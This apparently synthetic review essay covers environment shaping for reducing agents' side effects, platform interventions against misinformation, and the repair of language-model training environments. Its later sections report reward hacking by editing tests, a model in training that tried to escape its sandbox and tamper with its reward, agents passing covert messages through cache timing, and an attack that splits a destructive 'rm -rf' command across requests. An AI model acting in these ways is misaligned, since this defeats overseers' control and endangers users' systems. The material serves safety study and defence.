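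## Redesigning the surroundings of a trained agent

The owner of a household robot usually can't retrain it or attach a shield to its software, but can move the furniture. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021) turns this remedy into a procedure for reducing side effects, meaning damage that an agent causes while pursuing its goal because its model leaves out something people care about. In the paper's main example, a robot has to push a box to a goal as quickly as possible. Its model contains its own position and whether it is pushing the box, but not the rug in between, so it dirties the rug by pushing the box across it.

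A person could correct the robot each time, but the robot can learn from this only if its state representation distinguishes rug from bare floor. Changing a deployed system's model may also mean taking it out of service and retesting it. If the rug covers the whole floor, every route dirties it, so no change of policy will help.

### Planning and shaping in turn

The procedure involves an actor, here the robot, and a designer, usually the robot's user. Both have the same map of the room. The actor is given its task but no information about side effects. The designer knows which results are harmful and has a finite list of possible modifications, each with a cost.

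1. The actor computes its best policy for the current map and gives the designer some sample runs from start to goal.
2. The designer reconstructs the policy from these runs and estimates the harm it does. If the harm is within a tolerance δ_D, the search ends.
3. Otherwise the designer picks the most useful modification still on the list and applies it tentatively to the original room.
4. The actor plans again. If it can no longer do its task well enough, it returns no runs and the designer undoes the change.

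The designer then goes back to the second step. The search also ends when the list runs out or when doing nothing is the most useful option. If no modification brings the harm within the tolerance, the designer keeps the tested arrangement with the least harm.

"Well enough" has an exact meaning. Let V*(E₀) be the best task return in the original room E₀, and V(π′, E′) the return of the new policy π′ in the modified room E′. The actor accepts the modification if

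V*(E₀) − V(π′, E′) ≤ δ_A

where δ_A is the slack, the largest loss of task return that the actor will accept. The actor compares its new plan with the old one directly, so nobody needs a worst-case bound like the one for reweighted transitions.

The utility of a modification ω is the harm it removes minus its cost:

U(ω) = N(π, E) − N(π, E after ω) − C(ω)

N is the penalty for the side effects of policy π, and C is the cost in the same units. Suppose that the rug covers 12 cells, that the robot's shortest path takes 20 steps and crosses it, and that the way round takes 24. With the prices used in the paper's experiments, and a penalty of 5 for dirtying the rug, the options are

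| Modification | Cost | Harm removed | Utility | Steps after replanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Cover the rug | 2.4 | 5 | 2.6 | 20 |
| Remove the rug | 4.8 | 5 | 0.2 | 20 |
| Block access to the rug | 2.4 | 5 | 2.6 | 24 |

Covering the rug and blocking the room tie because the utility rule doesn't count the robot's time. If the designer tries blocking first, a robot with a slack of zero rejects the blocked room, and the designer tries the cover next. With a slack of 4, the robot accepts the blocked room and the search ends, although covering the rug would have removed the same harm without making the robot take any extra steps.

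The rule's harm prediction also assumes that the robot's policy won't change. If the way around the rug leads past a vase, blocking the rug may lead the robot to break the vase instead of dirtying the rug. The designer finds this out only from the next set of runs.

For a rug of 30 cells, the cover would cost 6, which is more than the harm, so the designer would leave the room unchanged. But Saisubramanian and Zilberstein let the designer spread the cost over many runs. Over 100 runs, the cover costs 0.06 per run, so it is well worth buying.

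The method applies only to side effects that are unwelcome but not safety-critical. This restriction is essential because the task takes priority. If no available modification works within the slack, the robot keeps dirtying the rug, and the same rule would be unacceptable for a machine that injures people. The robot's start and goal must also stay fixed, and someone must know the possible modifications in advance.

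### Changes that leave the policy alone

Blocking the rug changes the transition kernel, because a move onto the rug now leaves the robot where it was. Covering the rug makes its cells harmless but doesn't change the kernel over the states that the robot observes, since every move still takes it to the same cell.

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein call a modification policy-preserving if the actor's policy is the same before and after it. A modification is guaranteed to preserve the policy if the features the designer alters, F_D, do not overlap with the features the policy depends on, F_P. The actor always computes an optimal policy from F_P and breaks ties in a fixed way, so it arrives at the same policy if those features are unchanged.

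The choice between putting up a barrier and covering the rug matters most for a frozen policy, which may fail to get around a barrier but can cross a covered rug as it did before.

Some policy-preserving changes protect better than others. Moving the rug to a corner protects it only while the robot stays out of that corner, but covering or removing it works whatever route the robot takes. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein call the second kind of change robust, meaning that no policy within the slack can do more harm than the designer tolerates.

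It may be hard to tell what a policy depends on. The box-pushing robot uses only coordinates, but a robot that steers by camera might react to a white sheet on the floor, even though nobody meant the floor's colour to matter. Small changes in what an agent observes can have large effects. *Agent-Environment Alignment via Automated Interface Generation* (2025) reports a test of a language model on household tasks in a text simulation. Replacing the message "Nothing happens" with a hint about what to do first raised the success rate from 13.4% to 31.3%, with no change to the model.

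A second difficulty is that the actor calculates its return from its own model. If the protective sheet is slippery but the robot's model doesn't include it, the robot's plan and predicted time stay the same. The modification then passes the slack test, even though the box may slide off course.

### Box-pushing and driving in simulation

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein tested the method on a 15 by 15 grid with a rug and a vase. The robot moved as intended 90% of the time and slid to the right otherwise. The designer had 24 modifications to choose from. For comparison, other robots learned from a person who approved or disapproved of up to 500 of their actions.

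Feedback alone didn't reduce the harm, because a robot that gave up a disapproved action often replaced it with one just as bad. Robots that generalised from the feedback to new situations did somewhat better. With shaping, the designer needed at most five sample runs to choose a policy-preserving modification that avoided the harm. The methods ranked similarly in rooms where the robot couldn't avoid the harm by itself. Trying only three varied modifications worked about as well as considering the whole list.

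The test was easy because the list contained many good options. Every modification except blocking access to the rug and vase preserved the policy. The comparison counts the remaining harm and the cost of the task, but not the cost of the modifications. The results are good evidence that a few runs are enough to choose from a well-made list, which someone still has to write.

In the second simulation, cars cross a 25 by 15 grid with potholes. Each cell carries a penalty of 1 at high speed and 2 at low speed. Driving fast over a shallow pothole carries a penalty of 2, and over a deep one, 5. The designer, here the road authority, can fill potholes for 2 each or lower the speed limit in a zone for 0.5 per pothole.

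With several cars, the designer sums the harm removed across all of them. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein suggest that a lower speed limit may suit a quiet road, while filling the potholes helps everyone on a busy one. Their utility rule alone doesn't produce this switch, because it doesn't count the drivers' lost time. Both measures remove the same harm for the same potholes, and the speed limit's utility is always higher by 1.5 per pothole, however many cars pass. Only the slack can reverse the choice. With a slack of 25%, a car whose trip cost is 20 can cross at most five slow cells. A single car that exceeds its slack rules out the speed limit for all of them, and this becomes more likely as traffic grows.

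Tests of this version used 10 to 300 cars, each with a random start and goal and a slack of 25%. Shaping reduced harm substantially as the number of cars grew. With few cars, feedback sometimes worked about as well, but it requires someone to oversee each car. Testing only half the list cut computing time for 300 cars from 752 to 491 seconds.

With a single car, raising the slack was the most effective way to reduce harm. A slack of 15% reduced harm considerably when the designer's tolerance was also at least 15% of the original harm. It is puzzling that the reduction depended on a higher tolerance, since a designer who tolerates more harm should only stop searching sooner.

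### Whether people would do it

The method also depends on people being willing to modify the agent's environment. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein surveyed online workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and analysed 180 valid responses for each domain. In the household survey, 74.45% said they would put down a protective sheet. In the driving survey, 92.5% said they would install a sensor that detects potholes and limits the car's speed. Among those willing, 64% would pay $10 for the sheet (about 48% of all respondents) and 62% would pay $50 for the sensor (about 57% of all respondents).

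The driving figure has little to do with redesigned surroundings, because a sensor that slows the car is a shield fitted to the vehicle, whereas the designers in the driving simulation change the roads. The household figure is more relevant, but it comes from what people said about an imaginary robot. About 77% of the household respondents also said they would tolerate the side effects, so some of those who agreed to put down a sheet might never do it.

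### Designing for someone else's goal

Environment shaping is part of the wider field of environment design. Zhang, Chen and Parkes (2009), in *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent*, describe an interested party who can't control an agent but can make limited changes to its environment. For example, a website owner can rearrange a page, and a network operator can change the bandwidth of a link.

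If the interested party doesn't know the agent's preferences, it can learn about them through the changes it makes. It guesses the preferences, makes a change that would work if the guess were right, and watches. If the agent does something else, the interested party rules out that guess. With n possible sets of preferences, it comes within κ of the best achievable result after at most

⌈log₂⌈(G_max − G_min)/κ⌉⌉ + n

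rounds, where G_max and G_min bound the value of the result to the interested party. If values run from 0 to 10, κ is 1 and there are 20 possible sets of preferences, that makes 24 rounds. The method assumes that the agent doesn't think about how its behaviour will affect later changes. An agent that did could misbehave on purpose to get a more convenient room.

*Equi-Reward Utility Maximizing Design in Stochastic Environments* (Keren, Pineda and colleagues, 2017) describes a designer who shares the agent's goal of a higher reward. One example is a vacuum-cleaning robot that tends to slip. Laying a high-friction tile makes slipping less likely, so it does physically what Hiremath's reweighting does in software. The paper's algorithms search for the best modifications within a budget. On a standard delivery problem, one modification reduced the expected cost by an average of 28%, and two reduced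 it by 42%.

Such a design makes the agent safer only if the agent's reward reflects the harm. For example, moving a chair could shorten the box-pushing robot's path by opening a route across the rug. Keren and colleagues would count this change as an improvement, while Saisubramanian and Zilberstein would count it as damage.

*Configurable Markov Decision Processes* has the same aim but chooses the policy π and the kernel P together, so as to maximise the return J(P, π). Its algorithm moves each of them a little at a time, using a guarantee of the form

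J(P′, π′) − J(P, π) ≥ expected gain − penalty for the size of the change

and picks the step with the largest guaranteed improvement. In a racing simulation, where the settings were the car's stability and engine boost, adjusting them together with the driving worked better than alternating between the two. It was not worth adjusting the car while the driving was still poor. The algorithm's name includes the word "safe", but this means only that the return never falls from one update to the next. It offers no protection for anything outside the reward.

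### The smallest change that makes a policy optimal

A designer who already knows which policy the agent should follow can look for the smallest change to the environment that makes that policy the agent's best choice. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem as a security threat, with an attacker who alters the rewards and transitions during training, but the same mathematics applies to a designer with good intentions.

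The target policy has to beat every other policy by a margin ε. With |S| states and |A| actions, there are |A|^|S| − 1 other deterministic policies, but Rakhsha and colleagues prove that one only needs to check those that differ from the target in a single state. For the warehouse floor with eight cells and four moves, that leaves 24 policies to check instead of 65,535.

At the robot's junction, the designer wants the robot to take the long route, which is worth 5, but the short route is worth 6. To give the long route a margin of 0.5 without changing the rewards, the designer must lower the short route's value to 4.5, which requires cutting its chance of reaching the goal from 0.7 to 0.55. The construction that Rakhsha and colleagues use to bound the cost moves the removed probability to the state with the lowest value. Here that state is the spill, so the chance of a spill on the short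 route rises from 0.3 to 0.45.

A robot that learns under these conditions will settle on the long route and stop spilling, but it will spill more often while it learns. A robot whose frozen policy takes the short route will spill in 45% of its runs. Hiremath's reweighting instead makes the short route safer and therefore more attractive. A careful designer would send the extra 0.15 probability to a holding bay where the run ends without reward. The robot would have the same reason to take the long route, and the change would cause no extra spills.

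Changing the transition probabilities may also be impossible. Rakhsha and colleagues require each one to stay above a fraction δ of its original value, a limit also used in an earlier version of the work, *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (2020). If δ is 0.8, the chance of reaching the goal can't fall below 0.56. The short route is then worth at least 4.6, so the long route can't beat it by the required margin. Changing the reward is easier here, since a penalty of 1.5 on the short route is enough.

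One of their results is that if the attacker alters only what happens after actions the target policy would not take, the average cost of the changes falls towards zero as the agent learns, because the agent takes those actions less and less often. Likewise, a gate across a forbidden aisle is seldom used once the robots have stopped going there.

### Recent work

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein assume an actor that plans optimally. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) relaxes this assumption by allowing the agent's plans to fall short of the optimum by a fixed amount, and lets the designer optimise any measure. The agent may cooperate with the designer, compete with the designer or be indifferent. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) intervenes on one member of a team of agents instead of on the team's surroundings. This still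 changes the environment for the other members, because the targeted agent now behaves differently.

*ERUPT* (2025), an extended reality toolkit, could reduce the effort of trying out modifications in a real room. A user wearing a headset drags virtual objects around a workspace, and the software shows the robot's new path before anyone runs the robot. This matches the tentative testing in environment shaping, although the user would still have to notice that the new path crosses the rug.

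Lu, Hassibi and colleagues (2025), in *Learn to Change the World*, give the agent itself the power to change the kernel. Their example is a robot that has to cross a fast river and can first put down stepping stones, which the current may wash away. An upper-level decision process chooses the changes, and its states are the transition kernels of the lower-level process in which the robot moves. The reward for a change b to the kernel P is

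R(P, b) = Σ Q(P′ | P, b) J(π*, P′) − C(P, b)

where Q gives the probability of ending up with each new kernel P′, J is the best return available there, and C is the cost of the change. This has the same structure as the utility rule for environment shaping, with the agent's return in place of the harm removed. A robot that follows it has no reason to cover the rug, and if the user has blocked the rug, it will clear the way whenever the time saved is worth more than the effort.

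## Use on online platforms and with language-model agents

The company behind a messaging app or a language model has much more control over what an agent's actions lead to than the owner of a household robot, who can do little more than move furniture. The company's own software determines who receives a message and which websites a program can open.

### How a post passes from one user to the next

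For an algorithm that recommends posts, the users are part of the environment. Whether a post spreads among them depends on how many new sharers each sharer produces on average:

R = n × e × s

Here n is the number of people or groups who receive the post, e is the chance that a recipient sees it, and s is the chance that someone who sees it passes it on. The post spreads further with each round of sharing if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1. A forwarding limit caps n, recommending the post less lowers e, and prompting users to think again lowers s.

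Suppose n is 20 and e is 0.5. A post with s = 0.2 has an R of 2, and a forwarding limit of 5 lowers this to 0.5, so the post dies out. A rumour with s = 0.8 has an R of 8, and the same limit lowers this to 2. The rumour keeps spreading, but it gains 4,096 new sharers in the twelfth round instead of the fourth.

WhatsApp introduced such a limit, allowing users to forward a message to at most five people or groups at once. Since a group could have 256 members, one user could still reach 1,280 people in a single step. When the university researchers Melo, Vieira and colleagues wrote *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (2019), they knew of no evidence on whether the limit worked. They joined public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia, tracked 784,000 distinct images around each country's election, and simulated how content would spread through the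 network of groups. They concluded that the limit could delay misinformation considerably but not block highly viral content.

Their simulation used an epidemic model in which users are susceptible, exposed or infected. The standard version of this model has no state for people who have stopped sharing. On a connected network, anything that can spread therefore eventually reaches everyone, and a limit can only slow it down. A delay could still be valuable before an election. It could also reduce total reach if people lose interest in the meantime. Of the images that appeared in at least two groups, 80% lasted no more than two days.

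A forwarding limit applies to all posts and doesn't rely on a record of harm, so it can't single out the wrong post. But it slows useful posts, such as flood warnings, as much as rumours.

### Asking people to think again

*Digital Nudges Using Emotion Regulation to Reduce Online Disinformation Sharing* (2025) tested prompts on participants who had chosen to share a piece of disinformation. After a prompt designed to distract them, 66.3% still chose to share it, compared with 69.8% after a prompt to take another perspective and 77.9% after existing types of prompt.

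Everyone in this comparison had already said yes, so the starting figure was 100%, and asking again would probably have changed some minds whatever the wording. The gap of about 12 points between the best and worst prompts is better evidence that the wording matters. But the experiment measured what people intended to do, not what they did on a platform.

If the best prompt had the same effect on every user, it would multiply s by 0.663. A post with an R of 1.4 would then have an R of 0.93 and die out, but a post with an R of 2 would still have an R of 1.33 and keep spreading.

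Estimates of this kind depend on strong assumptions. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) uses a model to estimate how "prebunking" would affect sharing on Twitter. Prebunking means showing people short videos about manipulation techniques before they encounter them. The effect size comes from a field experiment on YouTube, where the strongest result was comparable to a rise from 50% to 56%. The model assumes that the effect carries over to Twitter, lasts a month, reduces sharing proportionally and does not change how much people view.

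### Showing people less of it

Platforms can also leave a post up but make it harder to encounter. *A dual typology of social media interventions and deterrence mechanisms against misinformation* (2025) calls this "reduction". One of its examples is Facebook ranking posts with exaggerated health claims lower in users' feeds. This is the closest existing practice to Hiremath's reweighting, because the post stays reachable but fewer people see it.

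*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) provides the best evidence on the drawbacks of filtering. It reports two randomized trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods. Each trial involved 100,000 users and made offensive content less visible to some of them. The filters did not significantly change how often people visited, how much they read or posted, or how much offensive content they posted.

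The filters reduced exposure without a detectable loss of use, which should reassure platform operators worried about losing visitors. The evidence on offensive posting is probably weaker, because few people post such content. If half the users in a trial had the filter and 1% of users normally posted something offensive, a fall to 0.9% would probably go undetected.

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports a large experiment that removed personalised recommendations from some users' feeds. Users who had previously seen the most toxic content shared fewer toxic posts afterwards. Users who had seen the least were shown more of it, because their feeds no longer reflected their tastes, but they did not share more toxic posts.

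Overall, users shared almost as many toxic posts when they saw fewer of them. The study divides the percentage change in toxic posts shared by the percentage change in toxic posts viewed. A ratio of 1 would mean that showing people 20% fewer toxic posts made them share 20% fewer. If the ratio is close to zero, they share about as many as before despite seeing fewer, so s rises by 25% as e falls by 20%, and R stays the same. One possible reason is that a feed contains more toxic posts than a user would share, so removing some makes little difference. Users without personalised feeds also searched more, which suggests that some people look for what their feed no longer shows them.

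The links in Hiremath's simulated graphs pass activity on with fixed probabilities, so those experiments could not show this reaction. On a real platform, reducing a post's exposure may protect the people who no longer see it but do little to stop its spread.

### Restrictions that last, and mistakes that last with them

The Nextdoor trials also support keeping restrictions in place. Users who saw less offensive content did not detectably post less of it, so they would presumably see more of it again if Nextdoor removed the filters.

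People also reshared old images in the Brazilian and Indian groups that Melo and colleagues followed. About 20% of shares came more than a week after an image first appeared, and some images were still circulating after two months.

A lasting restriction also preserves mistakes. Suppose 1% of a million posts are harmful, and a detector flags 90% of the harmful posts and 2% of the harmless ones. It flags 9,000 harmful posts and 19,800 harmless ones, so 69% of the restricted posts are harmless. The restriction also makes these mistakes harder to notice, because hardly anyone sees the restricted posts and there is little evidence that they do no damage.

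Letting restrictions expire helps if the detector's errors are random. If each restriction ends after a month unless the detector flags the post again, 396 harmless posts and 8,100 harmful ones stay restricted, while 900 harmful posts are released. But if the detector consistently misclassifies a dialect as abuse, it will flag the same harmless posts every month and they will stay restricted.

An audit can find such errors. Outside reviewers who read 300 randomly chosen restricted posts could estimate what share were harmless to within about five percentage points. Reading the posts is enough when the harm is in the text, but when the harm depends on how people react, the platform has to release some restricted posts and observe the reactions.

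Appeals can correct individual mistakes only if people know about the mistakes. Users hardly notice reduction, according to *A dual typology of social media interventions and deterrence mechanisms against misinformation*. An author whose post reaches few readers may think people weren't interested. A notice would let the author appeal, but a spammer could also use it to decide when to upload an altered copy. Readers are even less able to appeal, since they don't know what they missed.

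These safeguards work less well against censorship, where the operator intends the restriction. An operator that classifies criticism of the government as harm can renew restrictions when they expire and reject every appeal. The time limits, audits and correction trail that Hiremath proposes help against a censor only if someone the operator doesn't control can read the records and order the operator to lift a restriction.

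### Repairing the tasks that train language models

A language-model agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a web browser or a command line. Developers train these agents by reinforcement learning in many small environments, each with a task, some tools and a program that scores the result. If the scoring has a flaw, the agent can earn the reward without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking.

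Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 if its program passes a set of tests. An honest attempt succeeds 40% of the time, while editing the test file succeeds 95% of the time. The developer could subtract a penalty whenever a monitor catches the agent editing the file. If the monitor catches half of these edits, the penalty must exceed 1.1 before honest work has the higher expected reward. Alternatively, the developer could make the file read-only, so that the agent gets no reward for trying to edit it.

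The penalty changes the reward, while making the file read-only changes the transition kernel. Neither helps if a fault in the task makes an honest solution impossible. With a read-only file, the agent then has nothing useful to learn, so the developer has to repair or remove the task.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes such problems in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In February, a model in training began writing notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also added large numbers of caveats to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the environments before continuing. Discarding the training would not have been enough by itself, because the earlier model would have been just as likely to learn the same habits in unchanged environments.

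By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes to its production environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system behind them. It flagged over 10% of the environments for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks, and reinstated them only after repair. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. After security incidents in the summer, the company also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. When it wrote about the pause at the end of August, some of those environments were still waiting for manual review or a better monitor.

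To study the effects of flawed environments, Anthropic trained a model on 80 of them. In simulated tests, this model tried to break out of its sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and attacked other simulated systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward and to give advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader. The original model and several of Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree.

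This is good evidence for repairing environments, though it comes from the company that did the repairs. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the flaws from the effect of the extra training. Training a model on repaired versions of the same 80 environments would help separate the two.

OpenAI set out similar measures in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 29 September 2026. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines recommend checking training data with AI agents and people, and penalising models that exploit their environments. They also recommend hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to disguise it. OpenAI also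 recommends storing records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", so the guidelines describe its goals and are not evidence that the measures work.

### Taking away the internet

Developers can also block an agent's access to places where it could do damage. On 23 October, OpenAI announced that it had cut its most advanced models off from the live internet during training. Its statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), describes an "offline world" of stored web pages in which agents can still learn to browse, search and use applications. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that agents keep their browsers and coding tools but may communicate only with authorised agents.

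Training on stored web pages lets the agent practise most of the task while making real websites unreachable, at least in principle. But stored pages don't respond as live websites do, so agents may learn less about the live web. OpenAI considers live access unnecessary for training and for most evaluation.

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported in August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It was still holding back its largest planned training run, and many other jobs remained paused until they could move to more secure systems. It described the cost and delay to research as "great" but gave no total. It paused frontier training again in September and resumed on 1 October.

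In 2026, models at more than one company reached the live internet from test environments that their developers had believed were closed. Restricting access to dangerous states works only if the real boundary matches the one the developer assumed. A developer may assign a probability of zero to reaching an outside website, but a misconfigured network can still allow it. Anthropic believes its own incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

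OpenAI tests its boundary by assigning teams of agents to find a way out. It had kept some connected services for measurement, logging and authentication, and Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes the company as saying that the agents found weaknesses in almost every one. The agents also found a way to pass messages to each other by changing data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load. OpenAI says that none of the routes to the internet was easy to exploit without its monitors noticing. The outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research then found several more vulnerabilities, according to CNA's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. A list of repaired weaknesses doesn't show how many remain. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it should not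 rely on sandboxing alone.

Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of telling the model that it has no access. The instruction still applies if the isolation fails, which would make the claim of no access false.

### Guards that remember earlier steps

A guard that checks each action separately can miss a harmful plan spread over several steps. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to write one function that returns the text "rm -rf" and another that returns "/". The user then asks the agent to join the two outputs and run the result as a command. That command would delete the computer's files, but no single request contains it in full.

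The guard MAGE keeps a separate memory of safety-relevant events and uses it to judge each action before the agent carries it out. It works as a shield with a memory, so it changes the environment the agent faces. Dai and colleagues built a guard called ReDiR that instead changes the agent's behaviour from within. Before each action, an added component compresses the whole session into a compact signal and feeds it into the language model, whose parameters stay frozen. They train this component on attacks that scatter a harmful goal across several requests, each paired with a version that states the goal openly. The model's safe response to the open version serves as the training target for the scattered one.

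In tests on three small language models, attacks succeeded less than 8% of the time with ReDiR as the guard, compared with roughly 20 to 34% with the strongest competing guard. On eight kinds of tools left out of training, the rate stayed below 7%. The developers also report that the agents remained useful for legitimate tasks. Because ReDiR stops harmful tasks early, it cut the time spent on them by up to 89%. The developers ran these tests themselves, and the results may not carry over to the much larger models that companies use as agents.

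ReDiR keeps a record of only the current session, so an attacker who fails can start again with a clean record. If every attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, 20 attempts would give an 81% chance of at least one success. A guard that kept its record across sessions and locked the attacker out after three failures would reduce this to 22%, but only if it recognised the failures and the attacker could not open another account.

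*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused internal access to a long-running model after new kinds of failure. OpenAI restored limited access after adding a monitor that follows the whole course of a task, among other measures. OpenAI's August account describes a broader system in which simple detectors run continuously and pass suspicious activity to more thorough automated investigators. Staff must pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a critical alert is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. It gives no rate of missed attacks or false alarms that would allow a comparison with ReDiR.

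Keeping a memory across sessions creates risks of its own. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey drawing on 683 papers, points out that information can be harmless where an agent first stores it and become unsafe when the agent reuses it elsewhere. For example, a note that a user approved one file deletion could later serve as permission to delete other files. Similarly, a warning in a guard's record about one dangerous command could block a legitimate use of that command, and an attacker who could write to the record could add false warnings to stop the agent from working.

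Chen and colleagues also distinguish stopping a harmful event from removing its cause. A guard may block an attack while the stored instruction behind it stays in the agent's memory and takes effect later. They found little evidence on whether such influences stay gone once an agent resumes learning. A tester could adapt Hiremath's test to check this by running an attack, letting the agent continue with ordinary work, and then repeating the attack with the agent's stored records intact. The test would need to include ordinary tasks that resemble the attack, because a guard that refused everything would also make the second attack fail.
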